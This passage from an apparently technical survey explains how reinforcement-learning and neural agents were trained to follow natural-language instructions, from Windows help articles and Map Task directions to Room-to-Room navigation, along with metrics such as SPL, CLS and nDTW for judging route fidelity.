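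Reading the articles helped the agent explore. According to Branavan and colleagues, random clicking was an inefficient way to learn about Windows, and it was slow because each command took about a second and each restart about 30 seconds. When the researchers replaced the agent's stored observations with the same number from random clicking, it completed only 4.6 per cent of the articles. Training on annotated articles reduced its accuracy on instructions with missing steps from 61.5 to 49.2 per cent. The researchers explain that an agent trained this way explores less and so knows less about the screens it might need.

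The steps missing from these articles were ones the agent could discover by trial and error. "Open control panel", for example, gives the end state but omits how to reach it. If an article had not specified which of several end states was wanted, knowledge of Windows would not have helped the agent choose.

The 2010 agent learned from a simpler reward. It was positive if, for every sentence, the agent had used at least one object whose label matched the words it was carrying out, and negative otherwise. This covers the last sentence, but it still tests only whether words match, so an agent that clicked Restart would pass even if the article said "do not click Restart".

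### Learning from an expert's route

*Learning to Follow Navigational Directions* (Vogel and Jurafsky, 2010) replaced the check on words with a comparison against the correct route. It used the Map Task corpus of 128 recorded conversations, in which one person describes a route drawn on a map to another person who can't see the route. The maps show named landmarks, such as a diamond mine. The speech is much messier than the text of a help article, with repetitions, corrections and unfinished sentences.

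The agent reads what the first speaker said, one utterance at a time. Its state consists of the current utterance, the nearest landmark and the side of the landmark it is on. It can move to any side of any landmark, or stay where it is and go on to the next utterance. During training, the reward for a move depends on whether the route on the speaker's map also goes from the first landmark to the second, whether it passes the second on the same side, and how many words of the utterance occur in the landmark's name.

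Vogel and Jurafsky used a learning rule called SARSA, which estimates the value of actions instead of adjusting their probabilities directly. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy. The agent calculates it as a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s, a), and updates the weights after every move:

θ ← θ + α φ(sₜ, aₜ) [ R(sₜ, aₜ) + Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

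The rule is named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that includes the reward just received. Suppose the agent expected a total of 2 from a move. It gets a reward of 1 and expects 1.5 from its next move, so the new estimate is 2.5. The old estimate was 0.5 too low, so the rule raises the weights of the features that described the move. This agent can learn before it reaches the end of the text, unlike the policy-gradient agent.

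The researchers trained the agent on 96 conversations and tested it on 32 that used maps it hadn't seen. They compared the agent's route with the speaker's using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's moves between landmarks that were also in the speaker's route, and recall is the share of moves in the speaker's route that the agent made. F1 combines the two into one score out of 100. The researchers calculated a similar score for passing landmarks on the correct side.

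| Method | Order of landmarks (F1) | Side of landmarks (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest landmark, ignoring the directions | 32.2 | 52.2 |
| Policy gradient, as in the Windows experiments | 36.4 | 57.9 |
| SARSA | 48.2 | 61.2 |

SARSA clearly used the directions when choosing the next landmark, but it beat a method that ignored them by only nine points when choosing which side of the landmark to pass on.

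The learned weights show what the agent associated with particular words. When an utterance contained "above", the agent preferred to pass north of the landmark, but to travel south to get there. Vogel and Jurafsky suggest that people tend to say "above" when they are already above the landmark. The agent had trouble with "right", which speakers used for the right side of a landmark, for their own right, and as a filler, as in "right okay right go vertically up". The features recorded whether the word occurred in the utterance but not its grammatical role, so the agent couldn't tell these uses apart.

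### What the designers supplied

Reward mostly taught the Windows and Map Task agents which commands or directions went with words like "click" and "above", and how much weight to give a matching label. The Windows agent didn't have to learn what "Run" referred to, because the menu item was labeled "Run..." and one of the agent's features compared spellings. The Map Task agent could likewise find the diamond mine by its name, and Vogel and Jurafsky gave it a list of 16 spatial words to pay attention to. The puzzle agent had more to learn, because the squares had no names and it had to learn words like "row" and "column" from the moves that worked.

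All the agents also received their surroundings as a list of objects. The Windows agent could only detect objects from the standard Windows 2000 library, so it could not follow an article about a program with its own style of buttons. The agents also needed the text to be in roughly the right order. The Windows agent of 2009 could rearrange commands within a sentence but not across sentences, so it could not have followed a final sentence telling the reader to save a file before starting. The Map Task agent treated each utterance as containing at most one instruction, although speakers sometimes gave several at once.

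Branavan and colleagues required only that the reward correlate with the quality of the agent's actions. An agent can learn from such a reward if the reward's errors are random, because they tend to cancel out over many attempts. But if the reward never reflects a particular mistake, such as choosing the wrong setting in the right window, more training with the same reward wouldn't correct it.

The policies also had trouble with sentence structure. In *Alignment-Based Compositional Semantics for Instruction Following*, Andreas and Klein (2015) point out that a single flat list of features can't represent how the parts of a sentence combine. In "the bottom four from the second column from the left", for example, "second" and "left" identify the column, while "bottom" applies to the squares within it. A semantic parser can represent this structure, but it needs a formal language designed for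 the task. Andreas and Klein instead matched the grammatical structure of each sentence directly with a graph of the action and its surroundings, and outperformed earlier systems on the puzzles, the Map Task and MARCO's directions. However, their system learned from demonstrations and still took the graph from a simulator that listed the objects. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) removed the need for this list by giving the agent an image of its surroundings.

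## How was one neural policy made to obey many instructions?

Around 2016 and 2017, several research groups arrived at a similar design for instruction-following agents. One neural network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, a second does the same for what the agent sees, and a third combines the two and outputs a probability for each action. All three are trained together, from demonstrations or from reward, so nobody has to write a grammar, a formal language or features that pair words with commands. Together they form a language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, l). After training, a new instruction changes what the policy does without changing its weights.

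### Route directions without a parser

Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015), in *Listen, Attend, and Walk*, tried an early form of this design on the directions that the MARCO team had collected. Their network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, after each word. It reads in both directions, so the state hⱼ for word j also reflects the words on either side. Before each action, a part of the network called the aligner gives every word a weight αₜⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms a weighted average:

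zₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ (xⱼ, hⱼ)

Here xⱼ represents the word itself. The decoder, the last part of the network, combines zₜ with the agent's current surroundings and its memory of earlier steps to choose an action. For "go forward to the easel and turn left", the weights could be highest on "easel" while the agent walks and on "left" once it arrives. The network learns by imitating demonstrated routes.

Mei and colleagues' network followed 70.0 per cent of single sentences, compared with 65.3 per cent for Artzi and Zettlemoyer's parser, which had started with a hand-made dictionary. On complete directions, the network succeeded 26.1 per cent of the time and the parser 31.9 per cent. Mei and colleagues had only a few hundred complete directions to work with. When they removed the part that reads the sentence in sequence and gave the decoder separate words, success fell to 61.6 per cent on single sentences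 and 16.7 per cent on complete directions. They suggest that without word order the network can't tell "turn right before" from "turn right after".

This agent still received its surroundings as a symbolic list of the floors, pictures and furniture visible ahead and to either side. The aligner's weights show which words influenced an action, but unlike the parsers, the network produces no plan that a person could check.

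### Moving blocks from a camera image

*Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) gave its agent a camera image instead of a list of objects. The agent sees a simulated table from above, with up to 20 blocks, each marked with a logo or a digit. It receives a human-written instruction, such as "Toyota, right side of SRI". At each step it can stop or move any block a short way in one of four directions, for 81 possible actions in total. A typical task takes about 15 steps.

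A convolutional network encodes the current image together with the four before it. This network slides small learned filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern occurs. A second network encodes the instruction. The agent joins the two encodings and its last action into one list. Further layers use this list to select a block and a direction.

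The basic reward is 1 for stopping when the blocks match the goal arrangement, −1 for stopping anywhere else or attempting an impossible move, and a small penalty for any other step. Because an untrained agent hardly ever earns the 1, the researchers used reward shaping, which adds extra terms to the reward to guide learning. Their first term measures progress:

F₁ = φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ(s) = −(distance from s to the goal arrangement, in block widths)

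If a move brings the Toyota block from 5 block widths away from its goal to 4.5, F₁ is 0.5. Moving the block back gives −0.5, so the agent can't collect reward by moving it back and forth. The second term favours the action demonstrated from a nearby position, which helps when another block is in the way and the agent has to move away from the goal before approaching it.

Because every step now had an informative reward, the researchers could simplify the learning problem. Branavan's Windows agent had learned from one reward for a whole article. The block-moving agent instead learns as a contextual bandit, which means that it tries to maximise only the immediate reward of each action. Apart from a term that keeps the agent exploring, the update is proportional to

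Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ∂ log p(aₜ | cₜ; θ)/∂θ

where R is the shaped reward and cₜ is what the agent has to go on: the instruction, the images and its last action. Learning this way takes fewer attempts, an advantage with only 11,871 training instructions. However, the theorems that guarantee that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged apply to the total reward. For the bandit version, the researchers relied on their experiments.

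| Method | Average distance from the goal, in block widths |
|---|---|
| Copy the demonstration for the test task | 0.37 |
| Stop immediately | 6.23 |
| Move at random | 15.11 |
| Imitation learning | 4.95 |
| Policy gradient with total reward | 5.69 |
| Deep Q-learning (a neural method that estimates the value of actions) | 6.15 |
| Contextual bandit | 3.78 |

The bandit agent beat the other learners, but it closed only about 40 per cent of the starting distance to the goal. Imitation probably did worse because an agent that has seen only correct routes has no experience of recovering from a mistake. When the researchers replaced the shaped reward with the negative distance to the goal, which depends on where the blocks are rather than on whether the last move helped, the agent ended up further from the goal than if it had stopped at once.

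Part of the remaining error arose because the agent often failed to stop. On the development data, it took 28.7 steps on average, almost twice as many as the demonstrations, and in 55 per cent of attempts it was still moving blocks when it reached the 40-step limit. Misinterpreting the instructions seems to have been the larger problem. Another version of the system predicted only which block to move and where, and a perfect planner chose the route. It still missed by 2.8 block widths, compared with 3.6 for the full agent on the same data.

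The reward also narrowed the meaning of the sentences. Many positions count as the right side of the SRI block, but the agent could earn the final reward only if the blocks were within a total of one block width of the single recorded arrangement that the writer had been looking at. In effect, this reduced the goal set G(l) to that arrangement.

### Concatenation and gated attention

Joining the two encodings end to end, as the block-moving agent does, is called concatenation. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, compared it with a method in which the sentence multiplies the image features. Let x_I be the encoded image, consisting of d feature maps with H rows and W columns each, and let x_L be the encoded sentence. Concatenation flattens both into lists and joins them:

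M_concat = [vec(x_I); vec(x_L)]

The next layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, so each output is a weighted sum of the image numbers plus a weighted sum of the sentence numbers. At this point, the word "green" contributes the same amount whatever the image contains. Later layers have to learn that "green" should make green things matter more.

Gated attention builds that relationship in. A small layer turns the sentence into d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature map, and every value in a map is multiplied by that map's number:

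a_L = sigmoid(W x_L + b)

M_GA[i, j, k] = a_L[i] × x_I[i, j, k]

The index i identifies the feature map, and j and k give the position in it. The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so each a_L[i] works as a gate that lets a map through or shuts it off.

Suppose the agent sees a green torch on the left, a red pillar in the middle and a green pillar on the right, and that four of its feature maps happen to respond to green, red, pillars and torches. For "go to the green pillar", the green and pillar gates open (1) and the other two close (0). Adding up the maps at each position gives the following totals:

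| | Green torch | Red pillar | Green pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green map | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red map | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pillar map | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Torch map | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with all gates open | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for "green pillar" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total for "red pillar" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total for "green torch" | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When every gate is open, the three objects score the same. The instruction makes one of them stand out, so the later layers only have to learn to steer the agent towards whichever object stands out. In practice, gate values are rarely exactly 0 or 1, and training doesn't specify what each map should respond to.

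### Finding the green torch

Chaplot and his co-authors tested both methods in rooms built with the engine of the video game *Doom*. The agent sees the room in first person and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Each room holds five objects, one of which fits the instruction. The agent gets a positive reward for reaching that object and a negative reward for reaching any other. The episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 30 steps. The researchers wrote 70 instructions, such as "go to the short green torch" and "go to the largest object". They trained the agents on 55 and withheld the other 15, which combined attributes and objects in ways absent from the training set.

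In the easy setting, the objects stand in a row in front of the agent. In the medium setting, they are scattered but in view, and in the hard setting the agent may have to turn around to find them. The figures below are percentages of episodes in which the agent reached the correct object.

| Agent | Easy: trained / withheld | Medium: trained / withheld | Hard: trained / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
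| Reinforcement learning, concatenation | 100 / 80 | 80 / 54 | 24 / 12 |
| Reinforcement learning, gating | 100 / 81 | 89 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
| Imitation learning, concatenation | 86 / 71 | 23 / 15 | 20 / 15 |
| Imitation learning, gating | 97 / 81 | 30 / 23 | 36 / 29 |

Walking to one of the five objects at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time, so in the hard setting the agent that used concatenation and reinforcement learning had learned almost nothing about the instructions. The same design reached 100 per cent on trained instructions in the easy setting, so concatenation can represent what the words refer to. The agent probably failed in the hard setting because it had to learn this from rare rewards while also learning to search.

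The weak results for imitation are harder to interpret. Chaplot and colleagues attribute them to a lack of exploration, but their imitation agents, unlike the reinforcement learners, had no memory of earlier images. The program that supplied the demonstrations also read the target's position from the game engine, so it would turn towards objects that the agent couldn't see.

The network seems to have picked out properties of objects, judging by which instructions opened each of its 64 gates. Gate 36 opened for instructions that mentioned a pillar, and gate 8 for those that mentioned a skull-shaped key. No single gate opened for all the instructions with the word "object", which makes sense because the word doesn't specify what kind of thing to look for.

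All 70 instructions followed a few fixed patterns. *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction* (Misra, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) retested both designs on directions people had written for a route through a field of landmarks. The agent with gated attention stopped close enough to the goal on 31.9 per cent of test instructions, and the 2017 block-moving design did so on 23.2 per cent. An agent that stopped immediately scored 8.3 per cent. A new model, which first marked the goal in a panoramic image and then steered towards it, reached 36.9 per cent. People scored 63 per cent on a separate sample. On household instructions, such as putting the cereal in a cupboard, neither older design learned anything useful.

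Chaplot's doctoral thesis, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), later presented single networks trained by reinforcement learning as a method for short-term navigation. For longer tasks, it presented systems with separate modules and an explicit map.

Multiplying image features by numbers computed from the sentence has outlasted these agents. A close relative called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) scales each feature map and also shifts it:

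FiLM(F) = (1 + γ) × F + β

where the network computes γ and β from the instruction. *FRAM* (2026), a design for a compact robot policy, still uses it. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, added it to a policy built on a large pre-trained model of images and text, which controlled a two-armed robot. In one task the robot had to scoop raisins, pretzels or a mix of almonds and sweets into a bowl, depending on the instruction. Without FiLM, it went for the correct item 33 per cent of the time, which is what it would achieve by choosing among the three at random. Kim and colleagues explain that the policy had latched on to irrelevant patterns in the camera images. Pre-training on language had not ensured that the robot used the instruction.

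### When reward alone taught nothing

Hermann and colleagues kept concatenation but changed what the agent learned from. In their first experiment, the agent stood in a room equally far from two objects and received a single word that described only one of them. The 59 words covered shapes, colours, patterns, and relative sizes and shades. Picking the correct object earned a reward of 1, and picking the other earned −1. After millions of episodes of reinforcement learning, the agent had made no progress.

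The agent had to learn from scratch that objects differ from walls, that its actions move it around, and that the instruction word is related to the reward. A single reward at the end of an episode provides little information about any of this. The researchers therefore added auxiliary losses, which are extra prediction tasks that train the same layers at the same time. In one, the network predicts the next image from the current image and the agent's action, which trains its vision and teaches it what its actions do. In another, it predicts the instruction word from what the agent is looking at. In the other two, it predicts rewards and re-estimates the value of stored experiences. The agent learned fastest with all four.

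An agent trained to predict its instruction from the image could learn some of the vocabulary because words and objects occurred together. The word "fridge" appeared as an instruction only when there was a fridge in the room, so a network that learned to predict the word from the image had begun to connect the two, even if the agent never picked anything up. The reward taught the agent to go to the object that the word named.

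Much of the early training had little to do with words. When agents had to learn 20 new names for shapes, an agent that already knew two other names learned notably faster than one that started from nothing, and an agent that already knew 20 others learned faster still.

The researchers then withheld about a tenth of the possible pairs of a colour and a shape, such as "blue ladder", and trained the agent on the remaining pairs and on single colour and shape words. In the test rooms, both objects belonged to withheld pairs, so the agent couldn't find the right one just by rejecting a familiar combination. It learned to choose correctly, even when its training included no single words and it had to work out what "blue" and "ladder" each contributed from pairs alone. Training on pairs alone also took fewer episodes, perhaps because two words convey more about an object than one. Hermann and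 colleagues plotted only the best five of 16 training settings for each condition, so the results show what the design could achieve, not its typical performance. Other researchers later tested new word combinations more systematically.

Designers no longer wrote down what words meant, but to teach longer instructions they still had to arrange a curriculum, a series of lessons of increasing difficulty. To learn to fetch an object from the room with a particular floor colour, one agent needed four lessons, each with a larger layout or more objects and words than the last. Only agents that had mastered one lesson could solve the next. Another agent learned three kinds of instruction together, such as "pick the red object next to the green object" and "pick the red object in the blue room". It failed when it began training in two rooms joined by a corridor, but succeeded there after practising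 in a single room where patches of coloured floor stood in for rooms.

### One sub-policy for each named step

A single network has to learn from training that two tasks share a step. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave their agent this information directly, using a list of named steps called a policy sketch. In a game modelled on *Minecraft*, in which players gather materials and make things from them, the sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and the sketch for making a stick is "get wood, use workbench".

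Each name b has its own small network, or sub-policy, π_b. The agent follows the first sub-policy in the sketch until that sub-policy chooses the action STOP, which hands control to the next. The names have no meaning to the agent at the start, and it receives a reward only for finishing the whole task. But every sketch that contains "get wood" uses the same sub-policy for it. That sub-policy can earn reward in all of them only by doing something that helps to make planks, sticks and beds, and these tasks all require getting wood.

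Training uses a policy gradient with one adjustment. For each action that sub-policy b takes during task τ, the update is proportional to

(qₜ − c_τ(sₜ)) ∂ log π_b(aₜ | sₜ)/∂θ_b

where qₜ is the return that followed and c_τ(sₜ) is an estimate of the return to expect from that state in that task. An action becomes more likely if things turned out better than expected. The estimate has to depend on the task because getting wood is worth more, at that moment, when one easy step remains than when four hard ones do. Like Hermann's agent, this one needed a curriculum, starting with tasks that had short sketches.

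Andreas and colleagues compared this agent with a joint policy, a single network that received the whole sketch as an input, much as a language-conditioned policy receives a sentence. The modular agent completed 89 per cent of the tasks it had trained on, and the joint policy completed 49 per cent. The researchers then withheld two four-step tasks, making a bed and making an axe, and gave the agents only the sketches. Without further training, the modular agent succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts and the joint policy in 1 per cent. The researchers couldn't test a separate policy for each task this way, because such a policy had no way to use a sketch.

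These differences are large, but a sketch is more regular than a sentence, because someone has to break the task into steps and always use the same name for the same step. "Get wood" and "fetch some timber" would be two unrelated symbols. In the basic design, "get wood" and "get iron" are also unrelated, so the agent can rearrange familiar steps but can't work out a new one from its name. Andreas and colleagues described their method as complementary to instruction following and expected later work to replace the symbols with ordinary language.

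### What the designs took for granted

In the *Doom* rooms and on the block table, the policy received the same instruction at every step of an episode and had to judge from its memory or from recent images how much of the task remained. The user could not correct the agent during the episode. In a sketch, each STOP moves the agent to the next name, which marks its progress through the task, but the list of names is also fixed in advance.

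The designers also usually ensured that each instruction had exactly one right answer. Each *Doom* room contained one correct object and four wrong ones, so an agent told to "go to the torch" never had to decide between two torches. Hermann's single-word instructions always fitted just one of two objects. Hermann's instructions to "pick all" objects of a colour were an exception, but the agent still didn't have to choose among the objects that matched. None of these agents could ask a question, and nothing in their training would have made asking useful.

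Finally, each environment already had the information needed to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The *Doom* program chose an instruction first and then placed a matching object in the room, so it could give the reward without interpreting any English. The block-moving agent learned from sentences that people had written, but its reward came from comparing the true position of every block with the recorded goal. Training these agents without that information would have required some other way to judge whether they had carried out an instruction.

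## How well did agents follow human directions through buildings?

The agents in the *Doom* rooms and on the block table saw only simulated objects. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) instead used photographs of real buildings and asked people to write directions through them. Their dataset, Room-to-Room, soon became the standard test for agents that follow directions.

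### Room-to-Room

The photographs come from Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramas of 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. The camera positions, called viewpoints, are 2.25 metres apart on average, and the average building has 117 of them. Anderson and his co-authors joined the viewpoints into a graph, linking two wherever a robot could travel between them. An agent moves by choosing a linked viewpoint, and the simulator shows it the photographs from there.

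To create a task, the researchers picked a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and calculated the shortest path between them. They kept paths that were at least 5 metres long and had four to six links. Online workers wrote three sets of directions for each of the 7,189 paths, for a total of 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. The dataset is far larger than MARCO's corpus. The directions varied in detail. For one path out of an office, one worker wrote only to go left and then into the first room on the left, while the other two mentioned a hallway and the number of the office at the end.

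An agent succeeds if it chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal, measured along the graph. The goal set G(l) therefore consists of the viewpoints near one recorded location. Anderson and colleagues did not score the route, because many instructions don't specify one. They had also told the people writing the instructions that the robot only needed to reach the goal, not follow the exact path.

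Their first model was similar to Mei and colleagues' network, but it received images instead of a symbolic list of its surroundings. The researchers trained it by imitation in two ways. In teacher forcing, the agent stays on the correct path regardless of what it would have chosen. In student forcing, it follows its own choices, and the training program gives it the next step of the shortest path from wherever it ends up.

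| Success rate | Training buildings, new instructions | New buildings, validation | New buildings, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, then five moves forward | 15.9% | 16.3% | 13.2% |
| Teacher forcing | 27.1% | 19.6% | – |
| Student forcing | 38.6% | 21.8% | 20.4% |
| People | – | – | 86.4% |

In new buildings, the trained agent did only a little better than one that walked in a random direction. As training continued, its success rate kept rising in the 61 training buildings but soon levelled off in the others. Anderson and colleagues suggest that much of what it had learned about the link between words and images was specific to the training buildings. People tried a third of the test instructions, and their success rate shows that most of the directions were good enough to follow, although some writers had confused left and right.

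### A speaker to check the follower

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, paired the agent, or follower, with a second network called the speaker. The follower estimates P_F(r | d), the probability of a route r given directions d. The speaker, trained on the same human-written examples, estimates P_S(d | r), the probability that a person would have written d to describe r.

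The researchers first used the speaker to produce more training data, generating instructions for 178,000 new routes sampled from the training buildings. They trained the follower on these together with the human examples, and then on the human examples alone, because the speaker's instructions contained errors.

They also used the speaker to choose between routes. Given an instruction, the follower proposes up to 40 candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

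P_S(d | r)^λ × P_F(r | d)^(1−λ)

where λ determines how much the speaker counts. The best results came with λ = 0.95, which means relying almost entirely on the speaker. In one of their examples, the directions are to go through the door on the right and stop in front of the bed. The follower alone went through the wrong door and stopped at a table that looked rather like a bed. Suppose it considered this route 2.5 times as probable as the correct one, but the speaker was ten times as likely to produce these directions for the correct route. (These numbers are made up.) The correct route then scores 10^0.95 / 2.5^0.05, or about 8.5, times as high as the wrong one.

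Finally, the researchers simplified the agent's choices. The original agent saw only what was in front of it and turned 30 degrees at a time. The new agent saw the full panorama and selected one of the linked viewpoints directly. The table gives the success rate after each addition.

| System | Training buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Follower alone | 40.3% | 19.9% |
| With the speaker's extra instructions | 46.8% | 24.6% |
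| With the speaker choosing the route | 57.2% | 39.3% |
| With panoramic views and moves | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Part of the gain in the third row came from comparing many routes, regardless of which model ranked them. When the follower ranked the candidates itself, it succeeded 30.5 per cent of the time in new buildings, so ranking by the speaker added roughly nine of the fifteen percentage points.

The complete system succeeded in 53.5 per cent of cases in the test buildings, more than twice the previous best rate. But it had to inspect candidate routes before choosing one, and a robot in an unfamiliar building could only do that by travelling along them. For the official competition, Fried and colleagues changed the search so that a robot could physically carry it out. The agent then travelled an average of 1,257 metres per instruction to reach a goal about 10 metres away. Without any search,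 the follower succeeded in 35.0 per cent of test cases.

### Rewarding routes that match their description

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, moved this check from the test into training. After learning from demonstrations, their agent continues with reinforcement learning. It receives a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal, and 1 at the end if it stops within 3 metres. To this the researchers add a reward for the whole route:

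R_match = p(l | τ)

where τ is the route the agent took and l is the instruction. A network called the matching critic calculates the probability of reconstructing the instruction from the route, adjusted for the instruction's length. Like Fried's speaker, it learns from human examples, and it doesn't change while the agent trains. An agent that wanders to the goal through the wrong rooms should get less of this reward than one that walks past the things the instruction mentions.

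The agent succeeded in 43.1 per cent of test cases without searching, compared with 35.0 per cent for the follower. To see where the improvement came from, Wang and colleagues removed components one after another and measured success in the new validation buildings. The rate fell from 42.5 to 40.6 per cent without the matching reward, to 37.7 per cent without any reinforcement learning, and to 35.7 per cent with a simpler way of combining words and images. The matching reward contributed the least of the three. The researchers measured only whether the agent reached the goal and how far it travelled, so these results don't establish whether the reward made it follow the directions more closely.

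The critic could also miss an obvious failure. It gave 0.53 to a route that ended exactly at the goal, at the top of a staircase, and 0.54 to one that followed most of its directions but ended 5.5 metres from the laundry room where the agent was supposed to wait.

Wang and colleagues also had the agent try several routes for each instruction and imitate the one the critic scored highest. Doing this in the training buildings shortened its average route in the test from 15.2 to 12.0 metres, with almost no change in success rate. When they let it practise in the test buildings, without telling it where the goals were, its success rate rose to 60.5 per cent. The other agents had no such practice, so this figure isn't comparable with theirs, but a household robot could reasonably spend some time exploring its new home.

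### When the right place is not enough

All of these success rates ignore how the agent got to the goal. By 2018, researchers also used success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = success × shortest distance / max(length of the agent's path, shortest distance)

This penalises long detours, including the kilometre-long search. But an agent that takes the shortest path gets a perfect score even if the instruction describes a different one. In Room-to-Room the described path and the shortest path rarely differ, because every recorded path is the shortest path to its goal. An agent that is good at guessing where people want to go can therefore appear to be following directions.

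*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) introduced Room-for-Room, a dataset in which the described route is often not the shortest way to the goal. Each route joins two Room-to-Room paths, one ending within a set distance of where the other starts, and their instructions are joined too. The routes average about 20 metres, although the goal is only about 10 metres from the start.

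They also proposed a score called coverage weighted by length score, or CLS. Let R be the recorded route, with |R| viewpoints, and P the agent's path. The first part, coverage, measures how close the agent came to each viewpoint r on the route:

PC = (1/|R|) Σᵣ exp(−d(r, P) / 3 m)

Here d(r, P) is the distance from r to the nearest point on the agent's path. A viewpoint that the agent visited counts as 1, and one that it missed by 3 metres counts as 0.37. The second part compares the length of the agent's path with the length one would expect for that much coverage:

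LS = E / (E + |E − length of P|), where E = PC × length of R

CLS is the product of PC and LS.

Suppose a walkway with a viewpoint every 3 metres runs around a square courtyard with 6-metre sides. The agent starts in one corner, and the instruction says to walk around the far side of the courtyard, past the statue, and stop at the door. The door is in the next corner. The described route follows three sides, covering 18 metres and seven viewpoints, but the agent could reach the door by walking 6 metres along the fourth side.

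One agent takes the shortcut. Its distances from the seven viewpoints on the route are 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and 0 metres, which gives a coverage of 0.44. For that coverage, its path should be about 7.9 metres long but is only 6, so its length score is 0.81 and its CLS is 0.35. Another agent follows the route past the statue but stops at the corner before the door, 6 metres too early. Its coverage is 0.79, its length score is 0.87, and its CLS is 0.68.

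CLS doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visits the viewpoints. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a score that does. Dynamic time warping, a method long used in speech processing, matches two sequences that may run at different speeds. It pairs every point on the agent's path with at least one point on the recorded route, keeping both in order and pairing start with start and end with end. DTW is the smallest total distance between paired points that any such matching can achieve. The normalised score is

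nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × 3 m))

For the short cut, the smallest total is 30 metres, so nDTW is exp(−30/21), or 0.24. For the agent that stops early, the smallest total is 9 metres, so nDTW is 0.65. Ilharco and colleagues also defined SDTW, which equals nDTW if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

| Score | Takes the short cut | Follows the route but stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0 |
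| SPL | 1 | 0 |
| CLS | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| nDTW | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| SDTW | 0.24 | 0 |

Which agent did better depends on why the speaker gave the directions. The short cut is fine, and perhaps preferable, if the speaker only wants the robot at the door, but if the near side of the courtyard has a wet floor, the first agent has done what the speaker was trying to prevent. Jain and colleagues mention search and rescue, where the direct path might take a robot into an area more likely to collapse.

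To find out which score best matched human preferences, Ilharco and colleagues showed nine people a reference path and five other paths on a random grid, and asked which of the five they would prefer a robot to take if it were told to take the reference path. nDTW matched the person's ranking better than CLS in 162 sets of paths, and CLS matched it better in 46. This is good evidence that nDTW measures the similarity of paths as people see it. However, the participants saw no written directions, so the experiment didn't test whether the recorded path was the only good reading of an instruction.

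Room-to-Room's instructions often don't require the agent to take one exact path, because their writers were told that the directions only had to lead to the goal. Room-for-Room has the same problem, and some of its instructions are odd because a program joined texts that people had written separately. In one, the agent must go out of a door and wait, then turn around and enter the bedroom.

### What changed when fidelity earned reward

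Both groups also used their scores as rewards. Each trained one agent to reach the goal and another to also follow the recorded route. Jain and colleagues added CLS to the reward at the end of an episode. Ilharco and colleagues rewarded each step by how much it increased nDTW and added a reward for stopping near the goal. The figures below are for Room-for-Room in new buildings.

| Experiment | Reward | Success | CLS | nDTW |
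|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Goal only | 28.6% | 20.4 | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Goal and route | 26.1% | 34.6 | – |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Goal only | 28.7% | 33.4 | 26.9 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Goal and route | 28.5% | 35.4 | 30.4 |

In both experiments, the agent followed the route more closely and reached the goal slightly less often. The size of the effect is uncertain. Jain's goal-only agent had a lower CLS than an agent that moved at random, which scored 22.3. The goal-only agent travelled 32.5 metres on average, far more than the routes required, so wandering explains at least part of its low score, and it can't have been taking short cuts most of the time. The version of the goal-only agent that Ilharco's team wrote scored 13 points higher, which left much less room for improvement.

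In Jain's experiment, rewarding the agent for following the route also made it depend more on the text. With only the last five tokens of each instruction, the CLS of the agent rewarded only for reaching the goal stayed the same, while that of the agent rewarded for following the route fell from 34.6 to 25.3. The route reward made little difference on the original Room-to-Room paths, which training to reach the goal already encouraged the agent to take. It raised CLS from 47.4 to 50.9 and left the success rate almost unchanged.

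The *Room-Across-Room* dataset (2020) used new instructions instead of joining old ones. Its paths pass through a chosen sequence of rooms and vary widely in length, so an agent can't do well by always walking roughly the same distance. *PRET* (2024), a later navigation study, reports that the dataset has 126,000 instructions, split equally among English, Hindi and Telugu, and that they are longer and more detailed than those in Room-to-Room.

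### Taking away the graph

An agent on the viewpoint graph always arrives at the viewpoint it chooses, so it can't bump into a table or get stuck in a doorway. Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond the Nav-Graph* that this setup reduced navigation to a graph search guided by images. The graph showed the agent where it could go, even in a building it had never seen, and the simulator supplied the agent's exact position and heading.

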